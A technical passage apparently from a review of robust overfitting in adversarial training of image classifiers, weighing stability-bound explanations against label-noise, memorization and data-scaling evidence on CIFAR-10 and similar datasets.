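The theorem applies only when p curves upward in every direction around each image, and it does not guarantee any noise when the clean labels are certain, because then q = 1. It also assumes that the attack shifts the true label distribution, but a person would usually give an image the same label after a change of eight brightness levels. Dong, Liu and Shang approximate that distribution with the predictions of an adversarially trained network, so their "noise" may reflect the network's inability to determine the label from the image rather than wrong labels.

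Label noise could explain why error on clean images does not also rise, which argument stability cannot explain. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes small experiments in which networks fit training sets containing wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels increased, error under attack rose sharply, while error on clean test images grew much more slowly. A plausible reason is that memorizing a wrong label makes the network wrong in a small region around the mislabeled image. New images rarely fall into that region, but an attacker can push them there.

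More and colleagues prove that fitting noise forces a gap. For the squared loss, let σ² be the variance of the labels given the inputs, R the average clean training loss, and Λ a limit on how fast the model's output changes with the input. Then

robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Λε)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Λε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. At ε = 0 it is at least 0.21, so the theorem guarantees a larger gap on clean images. The σ² in this theorem is the noise in the clean labels. An explanation of why only robust error suffers would need the attack itself to add noise, as Dong, Liu and Shang propose.

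### Overfitting without an inner maximization

The experiment that bears most directly on the stability accounts removes the attack from the training loop. Dong, Liu and Shang took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, perturbed each once using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. At a perturbation radius of 16/255, the test error fell and then rose markedly. It did not rise when they trained on either the original images or images with Gaussian noise, even at a noise radius of 80/255, which they chose to make the test error comparable.

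Each training image here has a single perturbation that neither switches nor moves as the parameters change, so the training loss is a standard loss. The network still overfits, even though the mechanisms that Xing and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Tian and Mao proposed are all absent.

Kinks may still matter in ordinary adversarial training, since the radius here is twice the usual one and the training set is a tenth of the usual size. The memorization account is also compatible with stability analysis. The expected gap equals the average effect of replacing one training example, and an example is memorized if replacing it changes the model considerably near that example, so memorization is a form of instability. The account disputes only the claim that kinks or an expansive attack produce the instability. If awkward labels produce it, a bound that contains only n, T, the step size,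 the radius and worst-case constants leaves out the cause.

Results from very long training runs also fit the label-noise account better. With a fixed learning rate, the robust test error of a fairly large Wide ResNet fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. The error of a medium-sized network only fell and then rose, as usual, and that of a small network fell throughout. Ordinary training shows the same second fall, known as double descent, when many of the labels are wrong. The stability bounds for adversarial training on convex and nonconvex losses keep growing with T. Because they are upper bounds, they are compatible with a second fall, but they don't predict one.

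The jumps in the gradient are nevertheless real. Dong, Xu and colleagues derived the same limit on the size of these jumps, 2L_zε, a year before Xiao's group, and also looked for them in a network. They moved the weights of a freshly initialized network a short way in a random direction, recomputed the attacks and compared the gradients. The gradient of the PGD training loss changed abruptly even for tiny moves, while the gradients of the clean loss and the TRADES loss changed more gradually.

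They also used this to explain why PGD training failed to converge when they replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, while a network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy. Adding the clean loss early in training let PGD training converge too. So in this extreme case, jumps in the gradient prevented memorization instead of causing overfitting.

TRADES overfits less than PGD training. In their SVHN runs, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 2.5 points with TRADES and 7.5 points with PGD training. Smoother gradients could explain the difference, as a stability account would suggest. But TRADES also applies the one-hot label only to the clean image, so the memorization account predicts the same difference.

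### Which examples do the damage

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, deny that hard images are to blame. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0 to 10/255. At small radii there was no robust overfitting and most training examples had a small loss. At large radii the losses were spread widely. They then fixed the radius at 8/255 and removed examples according to their loss:

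- When they removed examples with large losses shortly before overfitting would begin, for instance at epoch 100, robust test accuracy still fell.
- When they removed examples with small losses from the beginning, it did not fall.

Most of the harm came from examples whose loss was large before the learning-rate cut and small afterwards. Yu and colleagues suggest that attacks on these examples have become too weak for the improved network, so training on them no longer improves robustness.

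The two groups may be describing the same images at different times, since a hard image's loss goes from large to small when the network memorizes it. If so, removing such images while their loss is still large should help. Dong, Xu and colleagues tried a similar method called co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects, for the other, examples that seem correctly labeled, normally those with small losses. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by only 0.75 points, compared with 7.72 in PGD training. Co-teaching filters examples throughout training, which may keep the network from starting to memorize the hard ones, whereas Yu and colleagues removed them much later.

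Each group also based a remedy on its diagnosis. In a method they call temporal ensembling, Dong, Xu and colleagues keep a running average of the network's past predictions for each clean image and penalize the network when its prediction under attack departs from that average. Dong, Liu and Shang replace the one-hot label with a mixture that gives 80% of the weight to the slightly flattened predictions of an earlier adversarially trained network and 20% to the original label. Yu and colleagues intervene when an example's loss drops below 1.5. They either scale the loss back up to 1.5 or compute the update at slightly perturbed network weights, chosen to raise the loss of such examples.

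The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The PGD rows show each group's own baseline.

| Source | Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | PGD training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| | Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
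| | Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | PGD training | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| | Mixed labels | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| Yu and colleagues | PGD training | 47.99% | 42.08% | 5.91 |
| | Loss scaling | 28.12% | 26.93% | 1.19 |
| | Weight perturbation | 50.70% | 50.32% | 0.38 |

Loss scaling can be set aside because its flat curve comes from a network with much less real robustness, which reaches 56.9% accuracy against 20-step PGD but only 28.1% against AutoAttack. The other methods that nearly remove the fall in robust accuracy all finish with higher robust accuracy than the best checkpoint of PGD training. This is better evidence than Tian and Mao had for their smoother attacks, which left the networks vulnerable to sign-PGD.

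Label smoothing, which takes a little probability from every one-hot label and spreads it evenly over the classes regardless of the image, barely helps. Labels that depend on the image help far more, especially when they match the network's uncertainty well. When Dong, Liu and Shang used a standard recipe that gives equal weight to a network's predictions and the one-hot label, robust accuracy fell by 2.43 points. It fell by only 0.25 points when they chose the weights and the amount of flattening to suit attacked images outside the training set.

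The weight-perturbation result is harder to interpret because the threshold for "small-loss" examples is so high. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct class, so these examples include almost everything that the network classifies correctly with any confidence. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, when a random guess gives 1%. The method therefore limits close fitting on nearly all examples, and its success does not show that a particular group of examples is harmful.

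It is also consistent with Xing and colleagues' account, because a method that prevents close fits would keep training away from the kinks they found at exact fits. Softened labels would do the same. To test whether these remedies work by stabilizing training, one could compare pairs of runs that differ in a single training example, with and without each remedy.

### Signal first, noise later

In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) ask how a network can classify new images well and resist attacks on its training images, yet fail when new images are attacked. They cite the stability papers as evidence that the gap in robustness between training images and new ones grows with training time, and they look for its cause in the training process.

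The paper first shows that such a network is easy to build. The construction starts with a classifier that is accurate but not robust, and replaces its output inside a ball of radius ε around each training image with that image's label. Attacked training images stay inside their balls, so they are classified correctly. New images almost always lie outside the balls, where the original classifier still applies, so clean accuracy stays high but new images remain vulnerable to attack. For n images with D pixel values each, a ReLU network needs only nD extra parameters to do this, up to logarithmic factors, but for some data distributions any robust classifier needs a number of parameters exponential in D.

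This explains why overfitting might be the easier solution, but not why training would find it instead of a solution that generalizes. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that some large networks have almost no adversarial training error and also generalize robustly, under conditions on the quality of the data, the separation between classes and the size of the perturbation. Fitting the training set under attack is therefore not enough to ruin robustness, which also depends on how the network fits the data.

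Li and Li follow training in a simplified model. Each image consists of patches. One patch contains a signal of strength A, pointing one way for one class and the opposite way for the other, and the remaining patches contain random noise. The training attack can change only the signal patch, and its radius is just below A. A two-layer convolutional network then goes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal well enough to classify clean images.
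2. The attack removes nearly all the signal from each training image, so learning more of it hardly lowers the loss, and the signal component stops growing.
3. The remaining loss pushes the weights toward the noise patches, until the network recognizes each training image by its noise.

At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are both close to zero, but robust test error is at least about one half. In a simulation with 20 training images, the network reached 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and Li set both the signal strength and the attack radius to 10. An attacker could therefore erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust test accuracy.

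Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, object that Li and Li's theory covers only two-layer networks and does not explain why a network loses robustness it already had. The second objection is important because Li and Li's theorem describes where training ends, which accounts for a large robust generalization gap but not for robustness that peaks and then declines.

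*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does obtain a decline, by adding images whose signal the network cannot represent. The network learns the signal in the other images after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ασ₀A³), where σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights. It memorizes noise from at least one of the unlearnable images after a number of steps proportional to n/(ασ₀ν³), where ν is the typical length of a noise patch. Leaving out constants and logarithms, memorizing the noise takes n(A/ν)³ times as many steps as learning the signal, which is 125 times as many with 1,000 training images and a signal half as long as a noise patch. Between these two times, the network relies on the signal. Afterwards it still has the signal, but an attacker can overpower it with the memorized noise direction. If all the images are learnable, the network never memorizes noise and its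 robust test error goes to zero.

However, the theory in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* assumes that the training attack changes only the signal patch, while the test attack can change every patch. The memorized noise makes the model vulnerable to the test attack because training never included attacks on that noise. In actual robust overfitting, training and testing use the same attack, so the attacker can also perturb the noise during training, which would make it harder to memorize.

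The experiments are more convincing. Sixty ResNet-18 networks, trained by six methods with ten random seeds each, all misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack at their best checkpoints. When such images replaced up to 20% of a training set of learnable images, robust overfitting in PGD training increased with their share.

The number of unlearnable images does not alone determine the size of the decline. For a larger network, WRN-34-10, the common set had only 1,559 images. Yet in Yu and colleagues' runs with 20-step PGD, that architecture lost 8.2 points by the end of training, slightly more than the 7.9 points lost by their ResNet-18 variant. This is consistent with the theory, in which a few unlearnable images are enough to cause the failure.

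Adversarial distillation, which trains a student network to match a robust teacher's predictions instead of one-hot labels, provides a further test. The choice of teacher made a large difference in five distillation methods. One teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images were almost certain, with an average entropy of 0.059, and its students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points from its peak. Another teacher's predictions were very uncertain, with an entropy of 1.882 out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. Its students lost 0.5 points and ended at 50.6% against AutoAttack, compared with 40.7% for the first teacher's students. Two teachers can differ in many ways, but over a larger collection, entropy on the unlearnable images also correlated strongly with student robustness, while the teacher's own robustness correlated negatively. Like the earlier results on labels,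 these suggest that uncertainty helps when it concerns the images that a particular network cannot learn.

In these models, memorized noise could well be the cause of the instability. If a memorized image is replaced, nothing trains the network to respond to that image's noise. Kinks and expansive attacks do not contribute to the instability in Li and Li's version. Once the network has learned the signal, the worst perturbation is always the same shift against the signal, so a small change in the weights does not change the attack abruptly. A stability analysis of these models would have to derive from the data how the distance between training runs grows.

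### The limit of very wide networks

Fu and Wang propose a mechanism that needs neither hard images nor wrong labels. They study fully connected networks as the layers become infinitely wide. The output of such a network stays almost linear in its parameters during training, so for the squared loss they can solve for the whole course of training. Let X be the clean training images, y their labels and f_t the network at time t. Then

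f_t(X) − y = e^(−KΞ(t)) (f₀(X) − y).

The matrix K, called the neural tangent kernel, records how much an update on one training image changes the output on another. In ordinary training, Ξ(t) is simply t for every image. In adversarial training it is a diagonal matrix with entries

Ξᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(kᵢ aᵢ(τ)) dτ,

where aᵢ is the strength of the attack on image i, and kᵢ measures how sensitive the initial network is to that image's pixels.

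So the attack speeds up learning on each image by a different amount, which is larger when the attack is stronger. For a single image with K = 1 and learning at double speed, the remaining error at t = 1 is 14% of its initial value, compared with 37% in ordinary training. At t = 10, both are below 0.01%. If the perturbations are small enough, the network eventually converges to the same function as it would without an attack. Fu and Wang conclude that long adversarial training undoes its own effect, and that this is the main cause of robust overfitting.

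The result depends heavily on how the attack is modeled. To make the problem solvable, the analysis replaces the fixed radius with an attack that follows the gradient of the loss for a set time. When the network fits a clean image exactly, the gradient of the squared loss is zero, so this attack does not change the image. Late adversarial training then becomes ordinary training. Sign-PGD with a random start, however, can keep moving pixels by the full radius even when the loss is tiny.

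The predicted end point, a network equal to one trained without attacks, also looks wrong. Such a network should be vulnerable on its own training images too, but in robust overfitting, robust training accuracy keeps rising. Actual networks also stay far from this limit. On 12,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255, the infinitely wide three-layer network trained without attacks has a robust test accuracy of 2.8%, while a three-layer network of ordinary width reaches 26.9% with adversarial training.

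One of their experiments is still useful for the memorization debate. Instead of letting training time determine the entries of Ξ, Fu and Wang chose them directly, using held-out attacked images. The infinitely wide network then reached 23.5% robust accuracy. Choosing how closely to fit each image was enough to give it most of the ordinary network's robustness.

This account is hard to reconcile with the stability view. If an adversarially trained network ends up like an ordinary one, it should also be about as stable, and its late decline in robustness would be unrelated to the influence of single examples.

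### The contest between network and attacker

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) treats adversarial training as a game between a trainer, who lowers the loss, and an attacker, who raises it. As long as neither changes strategy, robustness can stay roughly constant. Cutting the learning rate upsets this balance by letting the trainer fit the data more closely. The network then falsely memorizes non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but can be altered by a small perturbation. The paper restores the balance in three ways, by changing what the trainer or the attacker can do, and each substantially reduced robust overfitting.

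The learning rate cut can't fully explain robust overfitting, because Rice and colleagues saw robust error rise on SVHN before any cut, and Dong, Liu and Shang saw it rise on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate. An imbalance might also build up gradually as the network fits its training set, with the cut only speeding it up. A cut has the opposite effect on the stability bounds, which grow more slowly when the step size is smaller. But the false memorization could itself make the network depend on single examples, just as memorized labels could.

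Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to the attacker's objective. The goal is few classification errors, but training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. This is reasonable for the trainer, because a suitably scaled cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so making it small makes the error small. But the attacker maximizes the cross-entropy, and raising an upper bound on the error need not produce an error.

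Suppose there are three classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each. The second gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50. The cross-entropy is 1.08 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an attacker who maximizes it picks the first. The network still classifies that image correctly, and it is never trained on the second perturbation, which would have caused an error.

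Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. The trainer still minimizes a smooth loss, while the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises some wrong class's score farthest above the correct class's. Robey calls this attack BETA in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Robey and colleagues report that training this way gives robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, without robust overfitting.

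That result, like the small gap of KL-PGD, would be hard to explain with Xiao and colleagues' bound, which is the same for every attack within the radius. Tian and Mao's theory distinguishes between attacks, but it gives no obvious reason to expect an improvement here, because BETA's perturbation can jump whenever a different wrong class becomes the best target.

The label-noise account has a similar difficulty, since the labels are still one-hot and the radius is the same. Defenders of either account could reply that the new attack leaves the network fitting its training images less closely. Comparing the two training methods at equal robust training accuracy would test this explanation.

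## Whether a bound that does not shrink with more data can explain overfitting

The stability accounts also differ on the role of data. For a convex loss, the bound of Xiao and colleagues is L(η + 2L/n)αT, with η = 2L_zε. As the number of training examples n grows, the bound approaches LηαT rather than zero. In their 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues infer that robust test error would rise with T even with infinitely many training examples. Tian and Mao regard this remaining term as a limitation and designed their own bounds to shrink with n.

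The gap can be zero even if its upper bound stays positive. The term LηαT can therefore explain overfitting only if the gap itself stays large when there is plenty of data.

### The gap when data are plentiful

Suppose first that the number of steps T is fixed while n grows. SGD draws the differing example with probability at most T/n, so for a loss between 0 and B the expected gap is at most BT/n, whatever the attack radius. In the toy case (T = 10,000, B = 1, η = 0.01), this bound falls from 0.2 with 50,000 examples to 0.001 with ten million, while the term LηαT stays at 1.0.

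With this much data, training is a single pass, and each example is new to the network when SGD draws it. The example's expected adversarial loss before the update is therefore the robust test loss. If robust test loss rose, the loss on incoming training examples would rise with it, so training and test loss could not separate as they do in robust overfitting. For convex losses and exact attacks, the single-pass guarantee that Bassily and colleagues point out also limits the test loss. After 100,000 fresh examples (with D = 1), the expected loss of the averaged parameters is within 0.0055 of the best possible, while the term LηαT is 10.

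These arguments fail if T grows with n, for example if training always lasts 200 epochs. A standard covering argument handles that case. Suppose the network has p parameters that stay in a ball of radius R, and the adversarial loss lies between 0 and B and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

1. Cover the ball with N smaller balls of radius r. This is possible with N at most (1 + 2R/r)^p.
2. At the center of each small ball, the training loss is an average of n independent terms, so it is usually close to the expected loss. The largest gap among the N centers is on average at most B√(ln N/(2n)).
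3. Every other parameter vector lies within r of some center. Moving to that center changes the training loss and the expected loss by at most Lr each.

Whichever parameters the algorithm picks, it follows that

expected gap ≤ 2Lr + B√(p ln(1 + 2R/r)/(2n)).

This result is called uniform convergence because it covers all parameter vectors at once. If r shrinks slowly as n grows, both terms go to zero. The bound does not depend on T or α, and kinks in the loss do not weaken it, because the maximum over perturbations leaves the constant L unchanged. LηαT therefore cannot be the true size of the gap for large n.

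The Lipschitz condition is needed. Xiao and colleagues note that uniform convergence can fail in robust classification when the perturbation set is arbitrary, so Montasser and colleagues had to use a different kind of proof.

The covering argument determines the gap's behavior as the dataset grows without limit, but it is almost uninformative for CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the bound is about 29 when B = L = R = 1 and r = 0.001, while the gap itself cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take more than four billion images. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider it unclear whether explanations of this kind apply to practical neural networks. A large ε-dependent gap at n = 50,000 therefore remains possible, but showing that it exists would require other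 evidence.

### Distant parameters, equal losses

A lower bound could provide such evidence. Xiao and colleagues give one of order ηα√T + LαT/n, but it applies to the distance between parameters, which can change without affecting predictions. For example, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten in a ReLU network and dividing its outgoing weights by ten moves the parameters a long way, but leaves every output, and therefore the loss under every attack, unchanged.

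In their example, moreover, the data source can produce only two different training examples. Call them 0 and 1, and let ρ be the share of 1s in new data and ρ̂ their share in the training set. For any parameters θ, the gap is exactly

(ρ − ρ̂)(h(θ; 1) − h(θ; 0)).

The standard deviation of ρ̂ is at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.0022 for n = 50,000. The expected gap is therefore at most 0.0022 times the largest difference between the two losses, however long training lasts. The distance between the parameters has no such limit. If η = α = 0.01 and the model has at least a million parameters, the first term of this distance is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.1 after a million.

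The lower bound also needs a correction for large n. The theorem is about SGD, but its proof uses the average gradient over the whole training set at every step. When the number of steps T is far smaller than n, SGD probably never draws the differing example, so the expected distance between the two runs goes to zero as n grows. The lower bound of Xing and colleagues accounts for this with the factor min(1, T/n).

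Once training makes several passes, uniform stability can stay large while the gap vanishes, because it is measured at the worst test point, even if the data source never produces that point. In the two-example construction, we can add a test point whose loss changes linearly along the direction in which the runs separate. The two runs then differ in loss on that point by an amount of order Lηα√T for every n. Adding the point does not change the gap because it has probability zero. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* illustrates the same problem with a small network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. The test point with the largest certified change in loss usually lies far from the data.

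One experiment seems to contradict uniform convergence. Xiao and colleagues drew between 10 and 100,000 points from a 10-dimensional Gaussian distribution and minimized the loss ‖θ − z‖₁, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. They report that the generalization gap of SGD did not go to zero as the number of points grew, while the gap of a smoothed variant quickly did. But a direct calculation shows that with 100,000 points the expected gap is at most about 0.06, compared with a loss of about 8, for any algorithm that keeps each coordinate of θ between −1 and 1. A possible explanation is that the plotted quantity includes optimization error, since SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around the minimum.

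### The size of the bound that does shrink

For nonconvex losses, Tian and Mao bound the expected distance by 2L/(nβ) times the sum of G^t over all steps t, where the growth factor G is at least 2. This bound shrinks as 1/n only if the expansiveness q_c(π) of the training attack does not grow with n. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it puts no lower limit on c.

Their CIFAR-10 runs last 200 epochs with batches of 128, or about 78,000 steps. Even with no attack, G is 2 and the sum is about 2^78,000, or 10^23,500. With L = β = 1 and n = 50,000, the factor in front is 0.00004, which does little to offset a sum that large. The bound on the distance passes 1 after 14 steps, less than 4% of the way through the first epoch, and doubling the training set delays this by only one step.

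Part of the excess comes from the last line of the proof, which replaces every step size with the largest one allowed, 1/β. If we keep the actual step sizes α, the growth factor per step is 1 + α(β + L_z q_c(π)). With β = 1, no attack, and the usual step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the bound drops to about 10^1700, which is still too large to be useful with any conceivable amount of data.

The bound also shrinks only for some evaluation attacks. When the loss is measured with sign-PGD, the bound approaches a positive constant as n grows, and Tian and Mao acknowledge that their result then resembles that of Xiao's group. Their bound therefore has the defect they object to in the case where researchers usually observe robust overfitting.

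This constant cannot be the true limit of the gap either, at least for classification error. Running sign-PGD for a fixed number of steps and then classifying the image takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations, comparisons and exponentials. By a classical theorem, any family of such computations with finitely many parameters has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many labelings the family can fit. The gap in robust error under that attack must therefore go to zero as n grows, although the resulting bound, like the one from the covering argument, is far too loose to be informative for 50,000 images.

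### What more images do to the decline

The two readings imply different results for larger training sets. If the term LηαT causes the decline, adding images should hardly change the decline, because the term does not contain n. The best stopping time that Xiao and colleagues derive from their bound should hardly change either. With η = 0.01 and D = L = 1, it is 998 steps in the toy case and 1,000 steps with infinite data.

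Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, varied the number of images while holding the length of training fixed. The generated images came from an existing diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step and was trained only on CIFAR-10. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, with TRADES at a radius of 8/255. Every run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 draws each, or 20 million draws in total. In the runs with generated data, 30% of the draws came from the original images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

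| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

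The radius, the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule are the same in every row, but the fall shrinks from nine points to zero, and the best epoch moves from the first quarter of training to near the end. All the runs also use a short moving average of the weights, so weight averaging cannot explain the difference.

The conflict is greater with longer training. Using 20 million generated images and larger batches, Wang and colleagues raised the number of epochs from 400 to 2,400. Final robust accuracy rose from 63.8% to 67.3%, and every run ended within 0.3 points of its best epoch. Since the peak learning rate stayed the same, the sum of the step sizes grew about sixfold, and so would the term LηΣα. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked before epoch 90 and fell to about 45% by the end, whether training lasted 400 or 800 epochs.

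These results are hard to reconcile with a 2024 proposal by Xiao and colleagues. They treat poor robust generalization as the sum of robust overfitting, which they attribute to the ε term, and a shortage of data, which they attribute to the 1/n term. They list generated images as a remedy only for the shortage of data, yet in Wang's experiments generated images removed the late decline itself. In Xiao and colleagues' own experiments with pseudo-labeled images, which are unlabeled images that a classifier has labeled, the final gap narrowed as the share of such images grew. When they combined extra data with their smoothing method, each improved accuracy, but this does not show that extra data has no effect on the decline.

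L and L_z are worst-case constants, and their effective values along the training path may be smaller when there are more images to fit. The ε term might then still explain overfitting, but the explanation would depend on how the data change those values, which the theorem does not describe.

The 1/n term does not explain the result well either. In the 400-epoch runs, SGD drew each original image 400 times without generated data and 120 times with it. For a smooth convex loss, the proof by Hardt and colleagues limits the effect of replacing an image to 2L² times the sum of the step sizes at which SGD draws it. Adding generated data therefore lowers the limit for an original image only to about a third of its previous value, however many generated images there are. In the 2,400-epoch run, SGD drew each original image 480 times, and robust accuracy still did not decline.

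Memorization is a more natural explanation. Wang and colleagues report that as generated images are added, robust training accuracy falls while test accuracy rises. A network with many more images to fit has less capacity to memorize each one. Weaker attacks and free training have the same confound, but here the network also ends up much more robust. With a million generated images, its final accuracy is nine points higher than that of the best checkpoint from the run without them.

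The experiment does not strictly increase n, which in the theorems is the number of independent draws from the source of the test images. All the generated images derive from the same 50,000 originals, and replacing one original would also change the diffusion model. The experiment does show that many different, realistic images can prevent the decline without new photographs. Realism matters, since robust accuracy with a million images was 63.4% when the diffusion model took 20 sampling steps but 57.8% when it took only 5. Altered copies of existing images seem to be a poor substitute, since Wang and colleagues note that almost all earlier attempts to prevent robust overfitting by data augmentation alone had failed.

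Other groups had already seen the effect with an older diffusion model. Wang and colleagues report that in 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues used a million generated images and found that robust accuracy stayed stable after the learning-rate cut. That year, Gowal and colleagues found that the robust generalization gap narrowed as they generated more images.

### Bounds that a computer can evaluate

Worst-case constants such as L and L_z make all these bounds loose, and one remedy is to compute stability for a particular training run. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, from October 2026, does this with a method called abstract gradient training:

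1. Fix the training set and the algorithm's random choices. For every weight, keep a lower and an upper limit that together cover all the runs in which up to k training examples are replaced by anything.
2. At each update, compute the range of gradients that is possible within those limits, and move the limits accordingly.
3. After the last update, compute the range of the loss on a test point over all the weights that remain possible. The width of that range limits how much the replacements can change the loss.

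The result is valid without convexity or smoothness, but it concerns one training set, while the expected gap is an average over all training sets. To account for this, the paper computes the range for several values of k and multiplies each range by e^(−k/√n), which gives larger k less weight. It then multiplies the largest of these values by a correction that depends only on the confidence level and is about 3.9 at 95% confidence. The final bound shrinks like 1/√n if the effect of k replacements grows in proportion to k/n, and like 1/n under the assumptions of Hardt and colleagues.

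These bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones that are also guaranteed to hold. However, the experiments use ordinary training on small networks, or on a final classification layer on top of a larger network. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper and training gets longer, because the limits on each weight allow combinations of weights that no training run could reach.

Adversarial training would probably make this much worse. Once the limits on the weights allow a pixel's gradient to have either sign, the method must account for sign-PGD moving that pixel in either direction. The limits could then widen at every step by an amount proportional to ε, even on shared examples. The same growth produces the term LηαT, so a computed bound could have the same flaw.

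Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues do obtain informative bounds under attack in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*. They combine randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input, with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the risk of a network with random weights in terms of how far training moves the distribution of those weights from one chosen beforehand. Their method certifies robustness on new data for convolutional networks under ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. But it needs its own training procedure, and a certificate for the finished network does not explain why robustness would decline during standard adversarial training.

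A theoretical bound is unlikely to improve on a test set if the goal is only to guarantee robust accuracy. With 10,000 test images that played no part in training, a standard inequality gives robust accuracy under a given attack to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. A theoretical bound has to contribute something else, such as why robust accuracy declines or when the decline starts.

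### What a lower bound would have to show

Upper bounds cannot identify that cause, however tight they are made. To support the ε term as an explanation, a theorem would have to show that robust test loss itself goes up:

- For some smooth standard loss with β at most 2/α and a realistic attack radius, the expected adversarial loss on new data is higher at step T than at an earlier step, although the training loss has fallen.
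- The rise grows with ε and is absent at ε = 0 with the same data, step sizes and number of steps.
- The standard loss on new data does not rise along the same sequence of parameters, to match what Rice and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10.

By uniform convergence, any such rise must eventually disappear as n grows. A plausible lower bound on the gap would be a constant times the smaller of Lηα√T and √(p/n). But √(p/n) stays above 1 until there are more images than parameters. A WRN-28-10 has about 36 million parameters, yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments its decline disappeared with about half a million images. A convincing bound would therefore have to depend on some property of the data, such as how many images the network can fit only by memorizing them.

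The memorization accounts already have theorems closer to this form. Li and Li prove that robust test error ends at about one half or more in their patch model, and More and colleagues prove a minimum gap for models that fit noisy labels. Both results are about performance on new data rather than distances between parameters, and neither relies on jumps in the gradient.

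## Whether the bounds match real training runs

Without such a theorem, the case for the stability accounts rests on how well their upper bounds track actual training. Suppose that the true gap is roughly proportional to Xiao and colleagues' bound for convex losses, L(η + 2L/n)Σα. The gap should then grow with Σα, the accumulated step size, and grow faster at a larger radius. Robust test error should turn upward once the gap grows faster than the training error falls. With a constant step size, the sum of their bounds on the gap and on the optimization error is lowest at

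αT = D/√(Lη + 2L²/n),

so the turn should come at the same accumulated step size whether training takes many small steps or a few large ones.

### Runs at a fixed step size

To match this setting, Xiao and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed step size of 0.01. They used ℓ∞ radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 brightness levels (each 1/255). The attack's step size was a quarter of the radius on the CIFAR datasets and an eighth on SVHN.

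In these runs, robust test accuracy declined while robust training accuracy kept rising, and test accuracy declined faster at larger perturbation radii. Both results agree with the bound, although the memorization accounts also predict the effect of the radius.

They also continued training a robust ResNet-50 from Mądry's group on ImageNet for 50 epochs, and its robust test accuracy fell too. This confirms that robust overfitting occurs on a large dataset, but a single run at one radius cannot show how the decline depends on ε or T.

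Their most specific claim is that the decline is close to linear in T at a radius of 2 levels and closer to √T at large radii. They do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the older √T bound for nonsmooth losses becomes the smaller of the two bounds after (2L/η)² updates, a number that falls as the radius grows. If the switch comes after 40,000 updates at 8 levels, as with L = 1 and η = 0.01, it comes after 640,000 at 2 levels and after 25,600 at 10 levels. A run of 200 epochs with batches of 128 has about 78,000 updates, so the decline would change from linear to √T only in the runs at larger radii.

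That match depends on a value of η chosen for illustration, and there is a simpler explanation. Accuracy stops changing once the network has nearly finished fitting its training set, so a steep decline has to level off sooner, while a slow one can still look straight when training ends. Xiao and colleagues judged the rates from accuracy curves without error bars and give no fitted exponents, so the curves are poor evidence for either explanation.

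### The usual schedule

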